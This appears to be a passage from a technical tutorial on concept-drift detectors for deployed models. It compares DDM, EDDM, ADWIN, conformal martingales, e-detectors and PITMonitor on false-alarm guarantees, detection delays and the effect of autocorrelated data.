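The printed formulas for ECDD contain mistakes, however. At a 10% error rate, the formula gives L ≈ 1.91 for a target ARL of 1,000 and 2.15 for an ARL of 100, although rarer false alarms require a higher limit. With L = 1.91, any two errors within four successive examples trigger an alarm. That happens about every 47 examples at this error rate, so the ARL would be less than a twentieth of the target. The step-by-step listing also omits the square root in the standard deviation, though the text includes it. At the same error rate, this omission would shrink the margin to 30% of its proper size. Anyone who implements ECDD should recompute the limits by simulation.

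### DDM, EDDM and ADWIN

Three other popular detectors also monitor errors, with the following rules:

| Detector | What it tracks | When it raises an alarm | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | Error rate since the last reset, p, and its standard deviation, s | p + s reaches the lowest recorded p plus three times the s recorded with it | None |
| EDDM | Number of examples between errors | Mean plus two standard deviations falls below 90% of its highest value | None |
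| ADWIN | Average error in the older and newer parts of a window | The averages differ by more than a bound | At most δ at each step |

*Learning with Drift Detection*, by Gama, Medas and colleagues, introduced DDM, which tracks a model's error rate p. After i examples, the standard deviation of p is s = √(p(1 − p)/i). DDM stores p and s from the point when p + s was lowest and compares the current values with them. Gama and colleagues describe the alarm level as 99% confidence, but this is not a false-alarm rate of 1%, because DDM repeats the comparison after every example and always uses the lowest point so far.

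Suppose a model's true error rate stays at 20%, but by chance it makes only 12 errors in the first 100 examples. Suppose also that p + s is lowest at that point, where p is the observed error rate and s is its standard error. The alarm level is then 0.12 + 3 × 0.0325 ≈ 0.218. If the observed error rate over the first 400 examples is exactly 20%, p + s is 0.22 and DDM raises a false alarm.

Accurate models are even more prone to false alarms. Implementations of DDM usually start monitoring after 30 examples, and a model with a 2% error rate has a 55% chance of making no errors in that time. The stored minimum error rate and its standard deviation are then both zero, so the next error triggers an alarm.

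DDM detects changes more slowly the longer it runs without a reset. It averages the error rate over all examples since the last reset, so each new error changes the average less. If a 10% error rate doubles after 10,000 examples, DDM needs roughly 600 more to detect the change, and about 1,900 if the change comes after 100,000.

EDDM's threshold does not account for sampling noise. If errors occur at random at a constant rate, the standard deviation of the gaps between them is about equal to the mean. The sum that EDDM tracks, the mean plus two standard deviations, is therefore very noisy at first. After 30 errors, the default minimum in *Adapted Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) method*, a manual page for the R package heimdall, the sum has a standard error of about 22%, more than twice the 10% fall that triggers an alarm. The standard error shrinks to 10% only after about 144 errors,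 and by then the highest value on record is probably too high by chance. Every alarm resets the detector, so the noisy phase begins again. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) also describes EDDM as sensitive to noise and prone to false positives.

ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, has a real guarantee. It keeps a window of n recent results and considers the ways of splitting it into an older part of n<sub>0</sub> and a newer part of n<sub>1</sub>. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

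ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n<sub>0</sub> + 1/n<sub>1</sub>,

it drops the older part and reports a change. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. The factor n is a Bonferroni correction for the number of splits. For two halves of 500 results each and δ = 0.002, the bound is 17 percentage points, compared with 12 without the correction.

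Menelaus, a Python library, sets δ to 0.002 by default, and its documentation describes δ as the highest probability of an incorrect detection. But this limit applies to each step. Over 500 steps the limits add up to 100%, so the guarantee implies only that the ARL is at least about 250 steps.

The bound is so loose that ADWIN hardly ever raises a false alarm if the error rate is constant. At a 10% error rate, the difference between two halves of 500 predictions each has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so the 17-point bound is about nine standard deviations. Common implementations use a tighter bound of about 10 points, which is still more than five standard deviations.

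ADWIN raised 475 false alarms per run on the LED stream that Pesaranghader and colleagues tested, possibly because a new model's error rate falls as it learns, even if the data are stationary. ADWIN's rule responds to falls as well as rises, so it can report the improvement as drift. If the system then restarts the model, the cycle begins again. Ignoring alarms when the error rate has fallen would break this cycle.

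### Default settings on unchanged data

In *What Changed?*, Kentaro Oda measured how often these detectors raise false alarms. Oda generated ten random versions of each of four types of stream, all 20,000 examples long. Three types changed after 10,000 examples and the fourth never changed. The detectors monitored the errors of a simple classifier that kept learning. Oda first ran them with their libraries' default settings, then adjusted each one on separate streams that never changed until it raised no false alarms there.

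| Detector | False-alarm rate with default settings | After tuning to zero observed false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Page–Hinkley | 0.13 | Missed every drift in the SEA streams |
| ADWIN | 0.18 | Missed 60% of the drifts in the SEA streams, as before |
| DDM | 0.65 | No setting achieved zero |
| EDDM | 1.00 | No setting achieved zero |

Drift in the SEA streams shifts the cutoff that separates the two classes. This is subtler than drift in the STAGGER streams, which changes the whole classification rule. Page–Hinkley and ADWIN can avoid false alarms only by missing the subtler kind of drift.

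Oda chose both the streams and the tuning procedure for a test of a new detector, which had no false alarms and no missed drifts. This is a reason to be careful with the comparison, but it matters less for the EDDM result, which the noise in EDDM's statistic is enough to explain.

The ranking of the other detectors is less certain. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) finds that Page–Hinkley and DDM limit false alarms effectively, while ADWIN is more prone to them. This agrees with Oda about Page–Hinkley, but Oda found DDM more prone to false alarms than ADWIN. DDM's results in the benchmark varied strongly with the settings of the underlying model, which may explain the disagreement.

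Tuned thresholds do not always work on new data. Oda also rebuilt WATCH, a detector that uses a CUSUM-type score, and looked for a threshold with no false alarms. On two of five new streams with no drift, WATCH raised a false alarm at every threshold tried, up to 10,000.

If a detector has no formula for its threshold, a team can tune it on streams without drift, provided there are enough of them. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which monitors the quality of a language model's answers over long conversations, does this for CUSUM, Page–Hinkley, DDM, ADWIN and a moving-average chart. For each detector, it tries a grid of thresholds on stationary streams and keeps the most sensitive threshold that raises an alarm in at most a fraction α of the streams. The choice uses no data with drift, so it can't favour a detector that happens to suit the drifts in the test.

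*Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) reports results for such a grid. On a stationary stream, false alarms fell from 8.8 at the most sensitive setting to 0.9 at the strictest. On a stream with one abrupt change, the average delay ranged from 400 to 700 samples across the same grid.

### How many quiet runs a claim needs

Oda reports that the new detector had no false alarms in 40 runs. If the true chance of a false alarm in a run is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)<sup>40</sup>. For q = 5% this is 13%, so a detector with a false alarm in one run out of 20 could easily have produced the same result. The probability falls to 5% at q ≈ 7.2%. The paper gives an upper limit of about 9%, which corresponds to a two-sided interval.

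Only ten of the 40 runs contain no change, while the other 30 have 10,000 unchanged examples each. The ten unchanged runs alone give an upper limit of 26% on the chance of a false alarm in a full 20,000 examples.

Another way to use all 40 runs is to count their unchanged examples, of which there are at most 500,000. If the chance of a false alarm is constant, seeing no alarms in 500,000 examples gives 95% confidence that the ARL is at least about 167,000 examples. At 500 applications a day, that is 334 days, slightly more than the lender's target of 295.

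The smallest numbers of runs that support a claim at 95% confidence are:

| Claim: chance of a false alarm per run is below | Runs needed if none has a false alarm | Runs needed if one has |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Dividing 3 by a target false-alarm rate gives roughly the number of runs, all without a false alarm, needed to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. Gama and colleagues argued that DDM is robust because it never detected drift in the Adult data, which come from a single census. At the same confidence level, one stream without a false alarm is compatible with any false-alarm probability up to 95%.

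Measuring an ARL also takes many runs. For a geometric run length, the average of R runs has a relative standard error of 1/√R, so getting that error down to 5% takes 400 runs. Each run must continue until the first alarm, so at the lender's target the runs would last more than 300 years in total. Even confirming that the daily false-alarm rate is below 0.34% would take 880 days with no drift and no alarm, or about two and a half years. In practice, the lender has to simulate these days from its reference sample, and the result holds only if real applications arrive like random draws from that sample.

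## Guarantees that hold at every moment

Some detectors get their thresholds from a proof instead of a simulation. Their false-alarm limit holds however often the lender looks at the data and whenever it decides to stop, a property statisticians call anytime validity.

### Betting that something has changed

Suppose a bettor starts with £1 and bets that the share of self-employed applicants has risen from 20% to 25%, staking all their money on each new application. A self-employed applicant multiplies the money by 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, and any other applicant multiplies it by 0.75/0.80 = 0.9375.

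If the share is still 20%, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.9375 = 1, so the bettor's expected wealth stays at £1 however many applications arrive. If the share has risen to 25%, a typical day of 500 applications multiplies the wealth by about 40. High wealth is therefore evidence that the share has changed.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often a fair game produces such evidence by luck. For any α, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof is short:

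1. Let the bettor stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Stopping doesn't change the average in a fair game, so the expected wealth after n applications is still £1.
2. Let q be the chance that the wealth has reached 20 by then. In those cases the bettor holds at least £20, and in all others at least £0, so the expected wealth is at least 20q.
3. Therefore 20q ≤ 1, and q is at most 5%. This is true for every n, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is also at most 5%.

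A daily test at the 5% level will eventually raise a false alarm, whereas this bettor has a 95% chance of never raising one. The survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) covers many tests built on this principle.

### Bets on ranks

The bet above works because the lender knows the old share almost exactly. For most features, and for whole rows, nobody knows the old distribution. A conformal test martingale avoids the problem by betting on ranks. (A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, like wealth in a fair game.) The lender could build one as follows:

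1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is high for unusual rows. One option is the distance from an application to the nearest row in the training data. The rows used for training must not appear among the rows to be ranked.
2. Compute the score of each new application and rank it among all scores so far, including those of the reference sample. The conformal p-value is the share of scores that are higher, with ties broken at random. If 299 of the 30,000 reference rows have higher scores than the first new application, its p-value is about 0.01.
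3. Bet on the p-value with a function that is never negative and has an area of 1 between 0 and 1. An example is 0.5/√p, which pays more the smaller p is.
4. Multiply the wealth by the result, add the new score to the pool, and repeat.

If the rows are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, so the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. The expected factor is then the area under the betting function, which is 1. The p-values are also independent, even though each uses almost the same pool as the one before, because the order of the earlier scores gives no information about the rank of the next one. The game is therefore fair for any distribution of the data. An autocorrelated stream is not exchangeable, even if it is stationary.

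With the bet 0.5/√p, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row turn £1 into £25, above the alarm threshold of £20 for a 5% level.

According to *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), the first attempt to detect change points with martingales dates from 2005. In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vovk, Petej and colleagues applied the method to models that predict wine quality. They trained the models on white wines, then monitored them on more white wines followed by red ones. An alarm threshold of 100 limits the probability that a martingale ever raises a false alarm to 1%. They ran three martingales, each with a model trained on a different two-thirds of the training data, so the probability that any of them ever raised a false alarm was at most 3%. Requiring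 two of the three to agree lowers this limit to 1.5%.

The choice of score doesn't affect this limit, but it has a large effect on the delay. In a second experiment, the data switched to red wines after 1,000 white wines. For a neural network, the median delay was 55 red wines with the prediction error as the score and 88 with its absolute value. For a support vector model, the corresponding delays were 156 and 720. Using the distance to the nearest training row as the score gave the shortest delay, 29 red wines, and requires no labels.

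### Why old evidence slows detection

The bettor's average wealth stays at £1 when nothing changes, but only because of a few extremely lucky runs. In a typical run with the bet 0.5/√p, wealth shrinks by about 18% per unchanged row and is about £0.000000004 after 100 rows. The lender then needs fourteen p-values of 0.01 in a row to reach £20, instead of the two it would have needed at the start.

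Vovk and colleagues used much milder bets, which each multiply the wealth by between 0.5 and 1.5. Even so, the median wealth after a million unchanged rows was 10<sup>−1720</sup>. On the wine data, the wealth rose to about 10<sup>70</sup> over 1,599 red wines. At that average pace, getting from 10<sup>−1720</sup> back to 1 would take roughly 39,000 rows.

It might never recover, because later rows are ranked against a pool that includes the new rows. As the new rows accumulate, they stop looking unusual, the p-values move back towards uniform, and the bets stop producing growth. In one of the wine runs, growth stopped after about 900 red wines.

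*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which the detection delay grows in proportion to the length of the unchanged period, even though the betting function matches the change exactly. The delay is at least about 9% of that length, so a change after 10,000 rows takes at least about 900 more rows to detect.

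They also prove a limit on every method that works for all distributions and keeps the PFA at or below 5%. For any fixed number of rows before the change, some changes have barely more than a 5% chance of ever triggering an alarm, however long monitoring continues. After such a change, the stream differs only in its first few rows from one that followed the new distribution from the start. A long stretch of old data is therefore useful for ranking, but harmful if the bettor loses money on it. The lender can get the benefit without the losses by ranking against all 30,000 reference rows and placing its first bet when the deployed stream begins.

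### A new bettor at every step

Restarting the bets solves the problem of lost wealth. Nobody knows when the change will happen, so the Shiryaev–Roberts method starts a new bettor with £1 at every step and adds up the wealth of all of them. The calculation needs only one running total R. If e is the factor that the current row contributes,

new R = e × (old R + 1).

Suppose that R stands at 2 after 100 unchanged rows, and that four p-values of 0.01 follow:

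| | Before | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bettor since the start | 0.000000004 | 0.00000002 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000005 | 0.000003 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts total R | 2 | 15 | 80 | 405 | 2,030 |

The recursion also prevents a numerical error. Vovk and colleagues found that a program that stores the original bettor's wealth fails shortly before the 200,000th row, because the wealth falls below the smallest positive number a computer normally stores.

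After n steps, n bettors have entered with £1 each, so the expected total is n if nothing has changed. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, turned this property into a definition. An e-detector is a non-negative score whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected stopping time. The lender raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold A, and two guarantees follow:

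- The score is at least A at the alarm, and its expected value is at most the average time to the alarm. The ARL is therefore at least A.
- Suppose that the lender stops at the alarm or at step m, whichever comes first. The expected score is then at least A times the chance of an alarm by step m, and at most m. That chance is therefore at most m/A.

To meet its target of one false alarm in 295 days, the lender can apply the first bet in this section to each day's 500 applications and set A = 295. The chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is then at most about 10%. While the share is unchanged, a typical day multiplies the total by about 0.03. After a jump to 25%, a typical day multiplies it by 40, so the total usually passes 40 on the first day and 1,600 on the second.

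The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the lender can bet on several possible changes at once and average the totals without weakening the guarantee on false alarms.

Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with the points difference in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games. "No change" means that the team loses by at least one point on average, and the only other assumption is that no difference exceeds 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. Setting the threshold by simulation would have required a good model of the team's results, which varied too much from season to season to model well.

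Each restart also has to reset the betting strategy. Some bettors split their money between several betting functions, and during a long quiet period almost all of it ends up on the function that loses most slowly. A new bettor that inherits this split starts with nearly nothing on the function that would detect the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay can then grow with the square root of the ARL, whereas a fresh split at each start restores the logarithmic growth in Lorden's formula.

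### Limiting false alarms for ever

The Shiryaev–Roberts total eventually raises a false alarm because new money keeps coming in. To limit the PFA instead, the bettor who enters at step k gets a smaller stake w<sub>k</sub>, and the stakes add up to £1. The total wealth, including stakes not yet in play, is then a fair game that starts at £1. By Ville's inequality, an alarm threshold of 1/α limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α.

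Later bettors get very little. With stakes of 1/(k(k + 1)), the one who enters on day 1,000 has about a millionth of a pound and must multiply it by 20 million to reach £20. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend stakes that shrink more slowly, roughly as 1/(k ln² k). The table shows the approximate delay for a change on day 1,000 if the daily bets are ideal:

| Limit on false alarms | Growth needed | Delay, rise to 25% | Delay, rise to 22% |
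|---|---|---|---|
| ARL of at least 1,000 days | 1,000-fold | 1.9 days | 11 days |
| PFA of 5%, slowly shrinking stakes | 960,000-fold | 3.7 days | 23 days |
| PFA of 5%, stakes of 1/(k(k + 1)) | 20 million-fold | 4.6 days | 28 days |

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the slowly shrinking stakes are optimal for late changes. As T, the time of the change, grows, the delay approaches ln T divided by the information per step, and no other detector with the same PFA limit can do better. But for a change on day 1,000, ln T accounts for only half of the required evidence, and the 5% level and the shrinking stakes account for the rest.

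In the paper's simulations, the restarted method's median detection delay was up to about 350 times shorter than a single bettor's. The simulated detector used a fixed score and one betting function. The optimality proof is for a different, more complex version, which bets with a fixed list of functions but learns from recent data how to score the rows. At a 5% level, the restarted method raised a false alarm in one of 1,000 unchanged simulated streams of 2,000 rows, so a short run uses little of the false-alarm allowance.

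### Which detectors have these guarantees

Ramdas proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that a rule can be written as an e-detector with threshold A if and only if, for every stopping time, even one that depends on the data, the chance of an alarm before that time is at most the expected stopping time divided by A. A designer who wants this limit on false alarms therefore loses nothing by considering only e-detectors. The theorem doesn't help to find a good one, though, because the e-detector in the proof is just a score that jumps from 0 to A when the given rule raises its alarm.

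Rules that only have a long ARL correspond to a larger class, which Ramdas calls weak e-detectors. Averaging these can break the ARL guarantee. The detector described earlier, which tosses a coin to decide whether to raise an alarm at step 1 or step 7, has a score of 0 before the alarm and 4 afterwards, and its ARL is 4. Suppose a second detector uses the same coin and always does the opposite. At step 1, one score is 4 and the other is 0, so their average is 2. A threshold of 2 should give an ARL of at least 2, but the average always reaches it at step 1, so the ARL is 1.

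The e-detectors of Shin and colleagues need one set of distributions that count as normal and another that count as changed, such as "average of −1 or less" and "average above 1". *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes this requirement. Its detector keeps a separate Shiryaev–Roberts total against each distribution that the data might have followed from the start, and raises an alarm only when the smallest total reaches A. If nothing has changed, one of these distributions is the true one, and the smallest total can't exceed the total for that distribution, so both guarantees still hold. With shrinking stakes, the same construction limits the PFA.

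After a change, the old data provide strong evidence against every candidate far from the old distribution, and the new data provide strong evidence against those close to it. Saha and Ramdas prove that the delay is the best possible for long ARLs if, among other conditions, enough data precede the change. They derive versions for several cases, including averages of bounded data and normal distributions with unknown variance. The exact versions keep a separate total for every possible starting point, so the work per step grows with the length of the stream. At 500 applications a day, the lender would need to drop old starting points or work with daily summaries.

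### PITMonitor

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, a complete monitor of this kind. It checks whether a model's predicted probabilities are as accurate as they used to be. For each prediction, it computes the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that the model gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the model predicts a normal distribution with mean 200 and standard deviation 20, and the outcome is 220, the PIT is 0.84.

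An accurate model's probability integral transforms (PITs) are uniform, but PITMonitor tests only whether their distribution stays the same, so a model that has always been overconfident in the same way doesn't trigger an alarm. The monitor ranks each new PIT among the earlier ones to get a conformal p-value, and bets using a histogram of past p-values in 100 bins. It uses stakes of 1/(k(k + 1)) and an alarm threshold of 20, which keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%. Like the chart of Franck and colleagues, it needs the actual outcomes.

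Farran tested it on 10,000 synthetic streams, each with 2,500 unchanged rows followed by 2,500 changed ones. The other detectors monitored the same model's errors with the default settings of the Python library river. Delays are averages over the streams in which the first alarm came after the change.

| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Delay, abrupt change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, local change in three stages |
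|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |

PITMonitor detected the change in every stream in which it had not already raised a false alarm. HDDM_A, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, and DDM detected the local change in 52.5% and 22% of the streams, respectively. Four other detectors, including EDDM and Page–Hinkley, raised false alarms in more than 90% of the streams. Page–Hinkley's false-alarm rate was 13% in Oda's experiment, which again shows that a default threshold is a poor guide to the false-alarm rate when the scale of the data changes.

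ADWIN had a lower false-alarm rate and a shorter delay than PITMonitor. Its delay of 27 rows is probably as short as its settings allow, because river's version checks for a change only every 32 rows by default, and the first check after row 2,500 comes at row 2,528. However, ADWIN's false-alarm rate was measured on 2,500 rows of one kind of data, and there is no proven limit on that rate for an endless stream.

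PITMonitor's 3.8% false-alarm rate covers the same 2,500 rows, which leaves at most about 1.2% for false alarms in the rest of the stream. By row 2,500 the monitor has allocated 99.96% of its stakes, so its sensitivity to late changes is low. A bet that starts at that row must multiply its stake by about 125 million to trigger an alarm on its own.

The histogram also adapts slowly after a long period without change. The average alarm came 77 rows after the abrupt change, when the new p-values made up only 3% of the histogram. After 100,000 unchanged rows, reaching the same share would take about 3,000 new ones, and by then the p-values may already be drifting back towards uniform. Farran suggests using fewer bins or occasionally resetting the histogram. The learning version of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's detector scores new rows with a histogram of past ranks, which it fits only to the most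 recent short block of data.

### After the first alarm

Ville's inequality limits the chance of one false alarm in one run of betting. After dealing with an alarm, the lender starts a new run with £1, and that run has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. Over ten independent runs, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40%. Farran's experiments end at the first alarm, so they don't cover repeated runs.

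To keep the total at 5%, the lender can spread the level over the runs in advance, just as the weighted detector spreads its stakes over start times. It could give run j a level of 0.05/(j(j + 1)):

| Run | Level | Alarm line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 240 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 |

The levels of all runs add up to 5%, so the chance of a false alarm in any run is at most 5%. With ideal bets, the higher alarm line in run 10 delays detection by about 1.3 days for a rise to 25% and 7.7 days for a rise to 22%. If the lender expects only a few restarts, it can divide the 5% equally among the runs instead.

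After a real change, old and new rows are no longer exchangeable, so the new run must rank its rows only against data from after the change. The lender then has a short history again, which makes the detector weaker. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids some alarms of this kind by reweighting the conformal p-values so that mild shifts in the inputs don't trigger an alarm.

An ARL guarantee doesn't need such a budget. Vovk and colleagues cite a proof that, if the Shiryaev–Roberts detector restarts after every alarm, the long-run frequency of false alarms is at most 1/A. An ARL guarantee is more practical for a lender that expects to monitor for years and can handle occasional investigations.

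### The price of a proof

A proven threshold can be higher than necessary, which makes detection slower than with a threshold tuned by simulation. The difference is small for the Shiryaev–Roberts total. Vovk and colleagues set A to one million and simulated 100,000 unchanged streams. The first alarm came after 1.125 million rows on average, 12.5% above the guaranteed minimum average. By Lorden's formula, this excess lengthens the detection delay by less than 1%.

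The guarantee adds much more delay for CUSUM, which follows the most successful bettor instead of adding up the wealth of all of them. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 1% over a million rows, the bound m/A requires a threshold of 100 million. In the simulations, a threshold of 400,000, which is 250 times lower, was enough. With ideal bets, the lower threshold shortens the detection delay by 1.5 days for a rise to 25% and by nine days for a rise to 22%.

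The lender can get this saving and keep the guarantee for unknown distributions. Conformal p-values are uniform and independent for any exchangeable stream, so the simulation only needs uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. It needs no reference sample, and the resulting threshold works for every model and feature that uses the same bets. The method of Cobb and colleagues requires a new simulation for each reference sample.

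## When successive data depend on each other

The thresholds in the previous two sections hold for exchangeable rows, but rows that arrive over time often aren't exchangeable. A partner website may send its applicants in bursts, and today's temperature resembles yesterday's. Even when the distribution stays the same, this dependence can make a detector raise alarms many times more often than its stated false-alarm rate.

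### Why averages vary more

In the temperature series from the first section, each day's deviation from normal is φ times the previous day's plus independent noise. The correlation between days d apart is therefore φ<sup>d</sup>. Suppose a detector compares the mean of n successive days with the long-run mean, and let σ² be the variance of a single day. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances between its terms. Each of the n days contributes σ², and each of the n − d pairs of days at distance d contributes 2σ²φ<sup>d</sup>. Dividing by n² gives

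variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − d/n) φ<sup>d</sup>], with d running from 1 to n − 1.

If the batch is much longer than the reach of the correlation, 1 − d/n is close to 1 for all the terms that matter. The sum is then the geometric series φ + φ² + … = φ/(1 − φ), and the bracket becomes

1 + 2φ/(1 − φ) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

When successive days are correlated with φ = 0.5, the variance of the mean is 3 times what it would be if the days were independent. A test that assumes independence sets its 5% threshold at 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, but the true standard deviation is √3 times as large as the test assumes. The threshold is therefore only 1.13 true standard deviations, and the test raises a false alarm 26% of the time.

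| φ | Variance factor | Independent rows worth as much as 500 | False alarms at a nominal 5% | False alarms at a nominal 0.34% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 5% | 0.34% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 333 | 11% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 167 | 26% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 56 | 51% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 26 | 65% | 50% |

A larger batch does not help, because the factor doesn't depend on n. At φ = 0.9, a batch of a million rows still gives a false alarm 65% of the time. The false-alarm rate grows by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. At φ = 0.5, the 5% rate grows fivefold and the 0.34% rate grows 27-fold. The KS test, the PSI and MMD have the same problem because they also compare averages, such as the share of rows in a bin.

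Very weak correlations matter if they link many rows. Suppose the share of self-employed applicants varies from day to day around 20%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, because of weekdays or the weather. Nothing drifts, because each day's share comes from the same distribution. Two applicants on the same day have a correlation of only 0.0014 (0.015²/0.16), but each of the 500 applicants shares the day with 499 others, so the variance of the daily count grows by a factor of 1 + 499 × 0.0014 ≈ 1.7. The lender's lower threshold now gives a false alarm on 13% of days instead of 5%, and the higher one gives one every 35 days instead of every 230.

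Correlation between days shortens the run length of a CUSUM chart too. The lender's pair of charts has an ARL of 295 days if the daily counts are independent. Siegmund's formula, with σ² multiplied by the variance factor, gives an ARL of roughly 70 days when the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.2, and roughly 16 days when it is 0.5.

### A correct rejection that is still a false alarm

Conformal test martingales don't assume a variance, but they need independent p-values. Each bet multiplies the wealth by a factor that averages 1. The average product of two factors is 1 plus their covariance, so expected wealth stays constant over two bets only if the factors are uncorrelated. In an autocorrelated stream, unusual rows tend to follow one another, so small p-values come in runs.

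Suppose the bettor starts with £1 and uses the mild bet 1.5 − p, which multiplies their wealth by between 0.5 and 1.5 each time. With independent p-values, their average wealth after ten bets is £1. If all ten p-values are equal to each other, the average is £7.86. Real streams lie between these extremes, but the excess over £1 compounds over thousands of rows, and Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of an alarm.

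As with the temperature series, the test correctly rejects exchangeability, but the alarm is still false for a lender who wants to know about drift. No choice of α fixes this, because with enough data a good test will reject a false null hypothesis at any level.

### A monitor on real forecasts

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured how often this happens. They ran three large pretrained forecasting models on five public streams of transformer temperature, weather, electricity use and road traffic data. At every step, a model forecast the next 96 values. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that updates its estimates after each observation, learned to correct the forecasts. A conformal test martingale monitored the filter's forecast errors at the 5% level. Each alarm reset the martingale's wealth and temporarily made the filter adapt faster.

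The monitor differed from the textbook version in a few ways, such as ranking each score among only the last 250. Han and Qu therefore first tested it on independent random scores, and it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, even over 52,117 steps. On the real streams, it raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs. If the scores had been exchangeable, Ville's inequality would have limited the expected number of runs with an alarm to about 7. The median first alarm came at step 460, and each run had between 18 and 1,340 alarms.

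The 135 runs use only five separate streams, each tested with every combination of three forecasting models, three variants of the set-up and three random seeds. Han and Qu call these streams clean because they added no corruption, but the data may still have drifted, so some of the alarms may have been real.

In a second control, Han and Qu ran the complete system on synthetic streams with a smooth fixed pattern, independent noise and no drift. The monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs, usually more than 30 times per run.

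Replacing the martingale with an e-detector did not help. Two e-detectors, one Shiryaev–Roberts and one CUSUM, raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000. With a threshold of 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised a median of 320 alarms per run, compared with 1.3 to 5.2 expected on exchangeable scores. Both kept to their stated alarm rates on independent scores. An e-detector built from conformal p-values has the same weakness as the martingale because both rely on independent p-values.

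The alarms also increased the filter's error. During a short disturbance in the weather stream, the monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps, which kept the filter in its fast-adapting state. With one forecasting model, the error at the worst step was 12 times that of the same filter without a monitor. With the other two, the error grew so large in all six runs that the runs were stopped. Further tests showed that this came from the part of the alarm response that multiplies the filter's uncertainty by four.

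These extreme errors depended on the filter seeing all 96 true values immediately, which is impossible in practice. When the values arrived 96 steps late, no run had to stop, but the monitored filter's final error was still 44% to 138% higher than the unmonitored filter's. Han and Qu recommend running a monitor on exchangeable data and on clean real data before relying on its guarantee. The random-score control takes little compute and distinguishes a faulty detector from data that don't meet its assumptions.

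### Labels that successive scores share

*The Premise Is the Problem*, a follow-up by Han, Li and colleagues (2026), traced part of the dependence to overlap between forecasts. Each forecast covers the next 96 steps, and a new one starts at every step, so two successive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values. The monitor's score is the sum of the 96 squared errors, each divided by its expected size. Scores k steps apart share 96 − k terms, so if the noise in the target values is independent, their correlation is (96 − k)/96.

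Adding up these correlations gives a variance factor of 1 + 2 × 47.5 = 96. A 5%-level test of the average score that assumed independence would raise a false alarm 84% of the time.

Han and colleagues isolated the effect in a simulation without drift, with 60 runs of 20,000 steps. In one version, every forecast got fresh random noise for its 96 target values, while in the other, successive forecasts shared noise as they do in reality. Individual scores had the same distribution in both versions. The researchers used a textbook martingale, which ranks each score among all earlier ones and never resets its wealth. The wealth reached the alarm threshold in 2 or 3 of the 60 runs with fresh noise, in line with the 5% limit, and in 58 or 59 with shared noise. The counts vary slightly because the martingale breaks ties at random and the researchers repeated this step three times.

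In this simulation the scorer was given the true parameters, so learning did not affect the results. When the filter learned as it ran, the counts were 1 or 2 of 60 with fresh noise and 54 or 55 of 60 with shared noise.

Keeping only every 96th score removes the overlap. In the simulation with shared noise and known parameters, 0.9% of thinned sequences crossed the threshold, compared with 73.5% of matched blocks of unthinned scores, so having fewer scores does not by itself explain the improvement.

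On the real streams, the monitor raised an alarm in all 45 runs when it received every score. When it received only every 96th score, it raised an alarm in 11 runs if the true values arrived immediately and in 10 if they arrived late. Both counts are above the 2 or so that a 5% limit allows. The streams may have drifted, or the forecast errors may be correlated for reasons other than shared labels. There is evidence for such correlation, since the textbook martingale still crossed the threshold in all 45 runs when the researchers scored the pretrained models' own errors without any filter.

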